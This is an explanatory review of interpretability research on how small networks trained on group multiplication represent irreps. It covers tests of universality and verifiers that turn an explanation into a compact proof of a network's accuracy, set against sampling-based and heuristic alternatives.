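The universality hypothesis holds that networks trained on similar tasks develop similar internal mechanisms. If it is true, researchers can study a few small networks and apply what they learn to other networks. Chughtai and colleagues distinguished two versions. Under strong universality, the same features and circuits appear in all networks trained in similar ways. Under weak universality, the networks share underlying principles, but each implements them in a somewhat arbitrary way.

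For "A Toy Model of Universality", Chughtai et al. trained 50 networks on S5 that differed only in their random seed. Most learned two irreps, typically the sign and the standard irrep, but some learned more, and the irreps varied between networks. They also trained two kinds of network on seven groups and concluded that all of them used the matrix algorithm, but with different selections of irreps. They took this as evidence for weak universality and against strong universality.

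The ρ-set explanation revises the account of what the networks have in common, but it does not change the conclusion about strong universality. If anything, it allows more variation, since two networks that use the same irrep can still differ in their ρ-sets and in the vector a. It is also less certain than it seemed in 2023 that one common principle covers all the networks, because about half of those Wu and colleagues trained do not fit the full explanation.

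In the 50 runs, the networks learned the sign-standard irrep, which multiplies each matrix of the standard irrep by the permutation's sign, much less often than the standard irrep itself. This was puzzling because Chughtai and colleagues had expected the networks to prefer irreps of low dimension, and both of these have dimension four. According to the team, the sign-standard irrep also performs better for weights of a given size.

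Wu and colleagues explain the preference by the number of neurons each irrep needs. Five vectors are enough for the standard irrep, so a complete circuit takes 25 neurons. In the sign-standard irrep, an odd permutation that leaves object 1 in place sends b₁ to −b₁, so the set must also contain the negatives. This brings it to ten vectors, and a complete circuit takes 100 of the 128 available neurons.

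They also claim that ranking all the irreps of S5 by the size of their smallest ρ-set gives the same order as ranking them by how often networks learn them. The sizes for the nontrivial irreps are as follows.

| Irrep | Vectors in the smallest ρ-set | Pairs of vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Sign | 2 | 4 |
| Standard | 5 | 25 |
| One five-dimensional irrep | 6 | 36 |
| Sign-standard | 10 | 100 |
| Other five-dimensional irrep | 10 | 100 |
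| Six-dimensional irrep | 20 | 400 |

For the second five-dimensional irrep, the paper's list of smallest sets gives 12 vectors, which appears to be a slip for 10. The number of vectors equals the size of the group divided by the size of the stabilizer. The group has 120 elements and the same row gives a stabilizer with 12 elements, so there should be 10 vectors. Another table in the paper also gives 10.

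The irreps at either end of the order support the claim. The sign and standard irreps were the most common, and no network learned the six-dimensional irrep, whose complete circuit would need 400 neurons. The evidence is weaker for the irreps in between, because Chughtai and colleagues describe the sign-standard irrep and the two five-dimensional irreps as about equally frequent, although one of the three needs only 36 neurons and the other two need 100 each.

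Networks also do not always build complete circuits. One of the 128-neuron S5 networks in the 2023 paper used the sign, standard and sign-standard irreps and a five-dimensional one. Complete circuits for these would need at least 163 neurons, even with the two-neuron version of the sign circuit. The number of neurons required therefore plausibly explains why networks prefer the standard irrep, but it does not predict the whole order.

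Whether two networks have learned "the same thing" also depends on the level of description. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose that two explanations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Their test checks for this without knowing the explanations. It creates variants of each network by altering components that do not affect its behaviour on the task, then compares internal activity, allowing for linear transformations. If a network is no closer to its own variants than to the other network, the test treats the two as equivalent.

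Sun and Toneva tried this on networks that check whether a list of ten numbers is a permutation of 1 to 10. They built 100 networks for each of six known algorithms. On a scale from 0 to 1, pairs of networks with the same algorithm scored high, while pairs in which one network sorts the list and the other counts its entries averaged 0.01. The test also largely separated the GPT-2 and Pythia families of language models, in which other researchers had found different circuits for the same grammatical task.

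They did not apply the test to group multiplication, but their definition clarifies the dispute. Irrep sparsity and coset concentration are not equivalent, because each allows weights that the other excludes. Two networks with complete circuits for different irreps have the same explanation if it is given only in terms of ρ-sets, but different explanations if the irrep is specified. Weak universality concerns the explanation in terms of ρ-sets, and strong universality concerns the one that specifies the irrep.

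### Modular addition and other groups

In 2024, Chun Hei Yip, Rajashree Agrawal and Jason Gross identified a shortcut that replaces the sum over pairs of vectors in networks trained on modular addition. Wu and colleagues compare this shortcut with their own circuit. Each irrep of modular addition turns numbers into angles at some frequency. Let x, y and z be these angles. A neuron with phase φ computes ReLU[cos(x + φ) + cos(y + φ)] and has the output weight cos(z + 2φ).

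1. The sum of the two cosines equals 2 cos((x − y)/2) · cos((x + y)/2 + φ), so the phase appears in only one factor.
2. The neurons have phases spread around the circle, and adding up their outputs approximates an integral over φ.
3. The integral is proportional to |cos((x − y)/2)| · cos(x + y − z), which is largest when z = x + y.

This takes one neuron for each phase instead of one for each pair of vectors, but it introduces the factor |cos((x − y)/2)|, which depends on the inputs. For some pairs of numbers this factor is close to zero, and the frequency then barely separates the correct answer from the others, so the network needs other frequencies to compensate. A complete ρ-set circuit has no such factor.

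The irreps of modular addition are also complex, which means that their smallest form generally requires complex numbers, whereas all the irreps of S5 are real. Wu and colleagues made a preliminary study of other groups by converting complex irreps into real matrices of twice the size. The matrices that describe a neuron's weights then had approximately rank two instead of one. For quaternionic irreps, a third type, they had rank four. The team suspects that for complex irreps the networks run the ρ-set algorithm with complex numbers and keep the real part, but has not established this.

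None of this explains why training should favour single irreps. Depen Morwani and others partly answer this for networks with one hidden layer whose neurons square their input. As Wu and colleagues summarize the result, the solution with the largest possible margin must have the structure that Chughtai and colleagues observed. Stander and colleagues had suspected a connection of this kind when they could not explain why their coset neurons used only one irrep. Earlier theory links the largest margin to training, since networks trained with cross-entropy loss reach it as the penalty on large weights shrinks towards zero. But the networks in this dispute use ReLU and train with a fixed penalty, so the theorem makes their use of single irreps plausible but does not prove it.

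## Turning the explanation into a proof of accuracy

Stander and colleagues' interventions could not distinguish the coset algorithm from a different one, so Wu and colleagues needed a stricter test. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) had proposed using an explanation to prove that the network is accurate, then judging the explanation by how good the proof is. Anyone can establish a small network's accuracy by running it on every input. Someone who understands the network should be able to give a compact proof, which guarantees accuracy and takes less computation to check than the full run, because many inputs are instances of the same case.

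### The trade-off between length and tightness

Gross and colleagues trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to output the largest number in a sequence. In their main experiments, each sequence had four numbers from 0 to 63, which gives about 16.8 million possible sequences. They trained 151 networks with different random seeds, and the average accuracy was 99.92%. The networks work by giving more attention to larger numbers and copying the number that gets the most attention.

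The team wrote 102 proof strategies and tried them on all the networks. Running a network on every sequence gives the exact accuracy but takes about 140 trillion arithmetic operations. A much shorter proof uses the fact that attention takes a weighted average of the numbers' contributions. It checks only simple sequences, which contain the largest number, the last number and at most one other number. If the network is right on every simple sequence that can be formed from the numbers in a more varied sequence, it is right on that sequence too. This proof takes about 34 million operations and guarantees an accuracy of 95.3% on average. An even shorter proof takes about 2 million operations and guarantees 70.2%.

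The guarantees get looser because each shortcut leaves out some detail of the network, and the proof has to allow for the worst case of that detail. More accurate shortcuts give tighter guarantees. For example, Gross and colleagues replaced a table of attention scores with a simpler approximation in some of their proofs. At the same proof length, they got tighter guarantees for networks whose real table was closer to the approximation.

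Running the network on only some of the inputs also shortens the brute-force proof, without requiring any understanding of the network. Checking half the inputs takes half the time and can guarantee an accuracy of up to 50%. In Daniel Filan's interview *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*, Gross described this as the baseline that an explanation has to beat.

### Why a false explanation cannot raise the bound

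For the group networks, Wu and colleagues wrote programs they call verifiers. A verifier takes a network's weights, the group and a proposed explanation, and returns a lower bound on the network's accuracy. The bound must be valid for any explanation, even a wrong one, a requirement called soundness. Without it, someone could get a bound of 100% by writing that figure into the explanation. A verifier that always returns 0% is sound, but its bound is vacuous.

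The team's verifiers use the explanation only to build an idealized model, which they then compare with the trained network. For given inputs x and y, let f(z) be the trained network's logit for candidate z, and let F(z) be the idealized model's. For any wrong candidate z,

f(xy) − f(z) = [F(xy) − F(z)] − [F(xy) − f(xy)] − [f(z) − F(z)]

The first bracket is at least the idealized model's margin. The other two measure how far the trained network deviates from the idealized model in favor of the wrong answer. If the verifier can show that, for every wrong candidate, these deviations add up to less than the margin, the trained network must answer correctly.

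An idealized model based on a false explanation can have a large margin. But if the trained network does not resemble that model, the deviations are large and the verifier cannot count the input as correct.

### The two verifiers

The ρ-set verifier receives a list that assigns each neuron an irrep, a ρ-set, the vectors in its formulas and a strength. It then proceeds as follows:

1. Check that the matrices of the irrep really do permute the vectors of each claimed ρ-set.
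2. Check that the neurons of each circuit share the same vector a and have equal strength. The neurons of the sign irrep have to pass a similar test.
3. Build the idealized model from the formulas.
4. Run the idealized model on a single input pair and calculate the margin. Because the model is bi-equivariant, this margin holds for all 14,400 pairs.
5. For each pair, calculate an upper bound on the distance between the two networks' logits.
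6. Count the pairs for which the margin exceeds the distance. Their share of all pairs is the guaranteed accuracy.

Step 5 takes the most work. The verifier calculates only the activity of the hidden neurons in both networks, because finding the exact distance would require all 120 logits for every pair, which is as slow as brute force. It treats the difference in activity as a vector and multiplies its length by the length of the longest vector of output weights for any candidate. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the difference in activity can't change any logit by more than this product. Similar terms bound the effects of differences in the output weights and the bias.

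This one number covers all the candidates, but it is pessimistic because it allows for every neuron's error pushing a logit in the same direction, even if the errors mostly cancel in the actual network.

Let m be the number of neurons and |G| the number of group elements. Brute force takes time proportional to m|G|³, because it computes |G| logits from m neurons for each of |G|² pairs. The verifier takes time proportional to m|G|². With 128 neurons and 120 elements, these expressions come to about 221 million and 1.8 million, a ratio of 120. But in the measured runs, brute force took 2.20 seconds and the verifier took 0.75 seconds, so the verifier was only about three times as fast.

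The expressions show how the work grows with the size of the group, but they leave out constant factors. The verifier calculates the activity in two networks, subtracts one from the other and measures lengths, so it goes through its 1.8 million numbers several times. Gross told Filan that checking the idealized model takes very little computation, while bounding its distance from the real network takes as much as several runs of the network. Brute force also consists mostly of one large matrix multiplication, which computers perform very efficiently. These factors probably explain most of the gap, although the paper does not break down the times. The verifier's advantage should grow for larger groups.

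Wu and colleagues also wrote a verifier for the coset account. It replaces each neuron's input weights with their averages over the claimed cosets. The coset account specifies little about the output weights, so the verifier gives them a single value outside the neuron's coset and uses pessimistic assumptions for the rest. Because the account does not cover the bias, they trained separate networks without one for this test. They describe no verifier for the matrix account, which does not explain the ReLU computation.

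### Results on S5

The ρ-set verifier guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of the team's 100 S5 networks. Its bounds fell into two groups, one near 100% and one at 0%, with a mean of 50.4%. In the 0.75 seconds the verifier took, brute force could have checked about a third of the pairs, which would guarantee an accuracy of about 34%. The verifier therefore beats this baseline on average, and by a wide margin for some networks, but not for those with a bound of 0%.

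The coset verifier returned 0% for every network. Its idealized models had positive margins, but their distance from the trained networks was much larger.

The team found two ways in which many of the networks with poor bounds depart from the explanation. In some, the vector a varies between neurons in the same circuit. In others, the circuit lacks some pairs of vectors from the ρ-set. Either departure invalidates the derivation of bi-equivariance, so running the idealized model on one input no longer gives any information about its outputs on the others.

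The networks in which the vector a varies also have higher losses and larger weights, which suggests that training got stuck at a worse solution. They still have some regularity, since their different vectors a all lie in a two-dimensional plane. For the networks with missing pairs, Wu and colleagues speculate that the remaining neurons approximate the full sum, much as networks for modular addition approximate an integral.

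The other 55% of the networks had neither problem, and their mean bound was 91.7%. They account for essentially all of the overall mean, since 55% of 91.7% is 50.4%. The team identified the two problems by investigating poor bounds, so the 91.7% measures how well the explanation works where it applies, rather than confirming a prediction made in advance.

### Other groups, and loss instead of accuracy

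The verifier also gave non-vacuous bounds for some networks trained on S4 and A5. But 48% of the S4 networks and 78% of the A5 networks had one of the two problems, compared with 45% of the S5 networks. Missing pairs were much more common for S4 and A5 than for S5.

The team observed that pairs are more often missing when the ρ-sets are large relative to the group. A5 has only 60 elements, but an icosahedron has 12 corners, so a complete circuit for that ρ-set needs 144 neurons. The team gave the A5 networks 256 hidden units and a weaker penalty on large weights to make complete circuits more likely, but this had little effect.

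Accuracy doesn't measure how confident a network is, so Wu and colleagues also tried two methods of bounding the cross-entropy loss, but neither gave a useful bound. The first uses the margin M that remains for an input after subtracting the distance. The loss on that input is at most log(1 + 119/eᴹ). Any positive M guarantees a correct answer, but when M is just above zero, the bound is barely below the loss of a network that gives all candidates equal logits. Guaranteeing the trained networks' typical loss of 0.03 would require an M of about 8.3. The second method calculated the idealized model's exact loss and bounded how much the trained network's loss could differ from it.

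### In what sense the explanation is verified

A bound of 100% guarantees that the network is correct on every input, which testing a sample could not do. But brute force gives the same guarantee in about two seconds, so the proof is useful mainly as evidence that the explanation accounts for the network's accuracy. That evidence exists for about half of the S5 networks.

The verifier's calculation runs on a computer, but the part of the proof that shows its result is always a valid lower bound is an informal argument on paper. Gross said that one could carry out this part in a proof assistant, a program that checks every logical step. That might be worthwhile, because one lemma in the appendix, as printed, subtracts the maximum error in the logits from the margin only once, although the logits for the correct answer and a wrong one can both be off by that amount. The description of the verifier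 includes the missing term.

Wu and colleagues also set aside rounding errors. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so even the idealized models are not exactly bi-equivariant in practice. A fully rigorous proof would have to show that these small differences cannot change an answer.

Finally, the 0.75 seconds do not include the search for the explanation, so the threefold speed-up applies only to checking an explanation that someone has already found. The clustering step of the search is fragile, so the team ran the search several times for each network and kept the explanation with the best bound. This selection is legitimate because the bound is sound, meaning that no choice of explanation can push it above the true accuracy.

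### Does a poor bound mean a poor explanation?

A good explanation might yield a vacuous bound if it is translated clumsily into a proof. Wu and colleagues concede that this may apply to their treatment of the coset account, since some of their pessimistic assumptions may have been unnecessary. They therefore regard a tight bound as strong evidence for an explanation, but not a vacuous bound as strong evidence against one. The coset account's bound is 0% even though the account correctly describes the input weights. Still, the vacuous bounds for Wu and colleagues' own explanation were informative, because they led the team to the two problems.

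A deeper difficulty is that small errors add up in a worst-case bound. In the networks that find the largest number, the table of attention scores is the product of several matrices and has one dominant component, about 600 times as large as the next. Gross and colleagues tried to save computation by simplifying each matrix separately and bounding the errors, without multiplying the matrices out. The resulting bound was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee trivial. The leftover parts of the matrices looked like random noise, and the team knew of no way to prove, without heavy computation, that they do not reinforce one another.

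The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded that project, concluded that proofs are the wrong long-term goal for large networks. ARC argues in *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* that a proof has to rule out every possible interaction between a network's parts, including accidental ones, and that a lack of structure is hard to prove. For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of the decimal digits of π are zeros, though almost everyone expects it.

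ARC prefers what it calls heuristic explanations, which assume no further structure exists until someone points it out. For one of the networks that find the largest number, this approach gave an estimate much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs did. But the estimate can be wrong if the network contains structure that nobody has noticed. ARC hopes that a thorough enough search would make this unlikely.

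ARC also proposes its own measure of understanding, which adds how much an explanation assumes to how surprising the behaviour remains afterwards, both in bits. Its example is a logic circuit that outputs "true" for all 256 inputs. With no explanation, the surprise is 256 bits. Pointing out that one half of the circuit is the negation of the other takes 23 bits and leaves no surprise.

In the interview, Gross largely accepted the point about large networks. He did not expect compact proofs for today's unmodified language models to go beyond merging a few nearly identical inputs. He was more hopeful about high-stakes uses where developers are willing to alter a network to make proofs about it easier.

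Gross mainly defended proofs as a measure of understanding. He said that the project began as an attempt to produce proofs and changed its emphasis because they were so hard to get. Tests that check only whether an explanation is faithful can be passed trivially, since the whole network is a perfectly faithful explanation of itself. But that explanation does not shorten the proof, so it does not count as understanding under this measure. By the same standard, Gross judged most current interpretability research to be only slightly better than brute force.

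But Gross also told Filan, who had managed Wu's research on the group networks, that essentially all the work in these proofs goes into error terms. A score can therefore depend as much on a team's skill at bounding errors as on its insight into the algorithm. Gross replied that an explanation must cover both how a network could solve the task at all and why this particular network comes close to that ideal. The error terms belong to the second question. He added that the same techniques for bounding them had worked for finding the largest number, group multiplication and modular addition.

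### Checking by sampling

In *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025) treat an explanation as a program with the same sequence of steps as the network. They set four conditions, which they call axioms, instead of using worst-case bounds. Two compare the program's intermediate results with the network's, one after all the steps up to a given point and one for each step separately. The other two require the final answer to stay the same when parts of the program replace the corresponding parts of the network, either cumulatively or one at a time.

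Each condition only has to hold with high probability, so a researcher can test it on a sample of inputs and calculate a confidence interval. Palumbo and colleagues did this for a network that performs modular addition and for one that decides whether simple logical formulas can be true.

The axioms include cumulative conditions because small errors in single steps can add up, which also makes compact proofs loose. A sample shows how much the errors add up on typical inputs, whereas a proof must cover the worst case. Checking the axioms on a sample therefore takes less computation than a proof, but it can miss rare failures. The axioms also don't favor explanations that reduce the amount of computation.

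### Attempts on larger networks

*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) says the main obstacle to using compact proofs on larger networks is that each proof must be written by hand. It proposes deriving the proof from a crosscoder, an auxiliary network that describes the activity in all of a model's layers as a combination of a few features from a long learned list.

Gross outlined the idea to Filan while the research was still early. If features did not affect one another, one could run each feature through the model once instead of every piece of text. Since features do interact, the proof also has to bound the effect of each pair, so the computation required grows with the square of the number of features. Gross expected the resulting bounds to be almost certainly vacuous. He wanted to use the size of the interaction terms to find where the crosscoder's description of the model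 is incomplete.

Other researchers are trying to prove different properties of explanations. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) seeks provable guarantees for the automated discovery of circuits, the parts of a network responsible for a given behaviour. *Certified Circuits* (2026) guarantees that a circuit stays stable when the set of examples used to find it changes within certain limits. A stable circuit may still capture only part of the computation, and its stability does not imply a lower bound on the network's accuracy.
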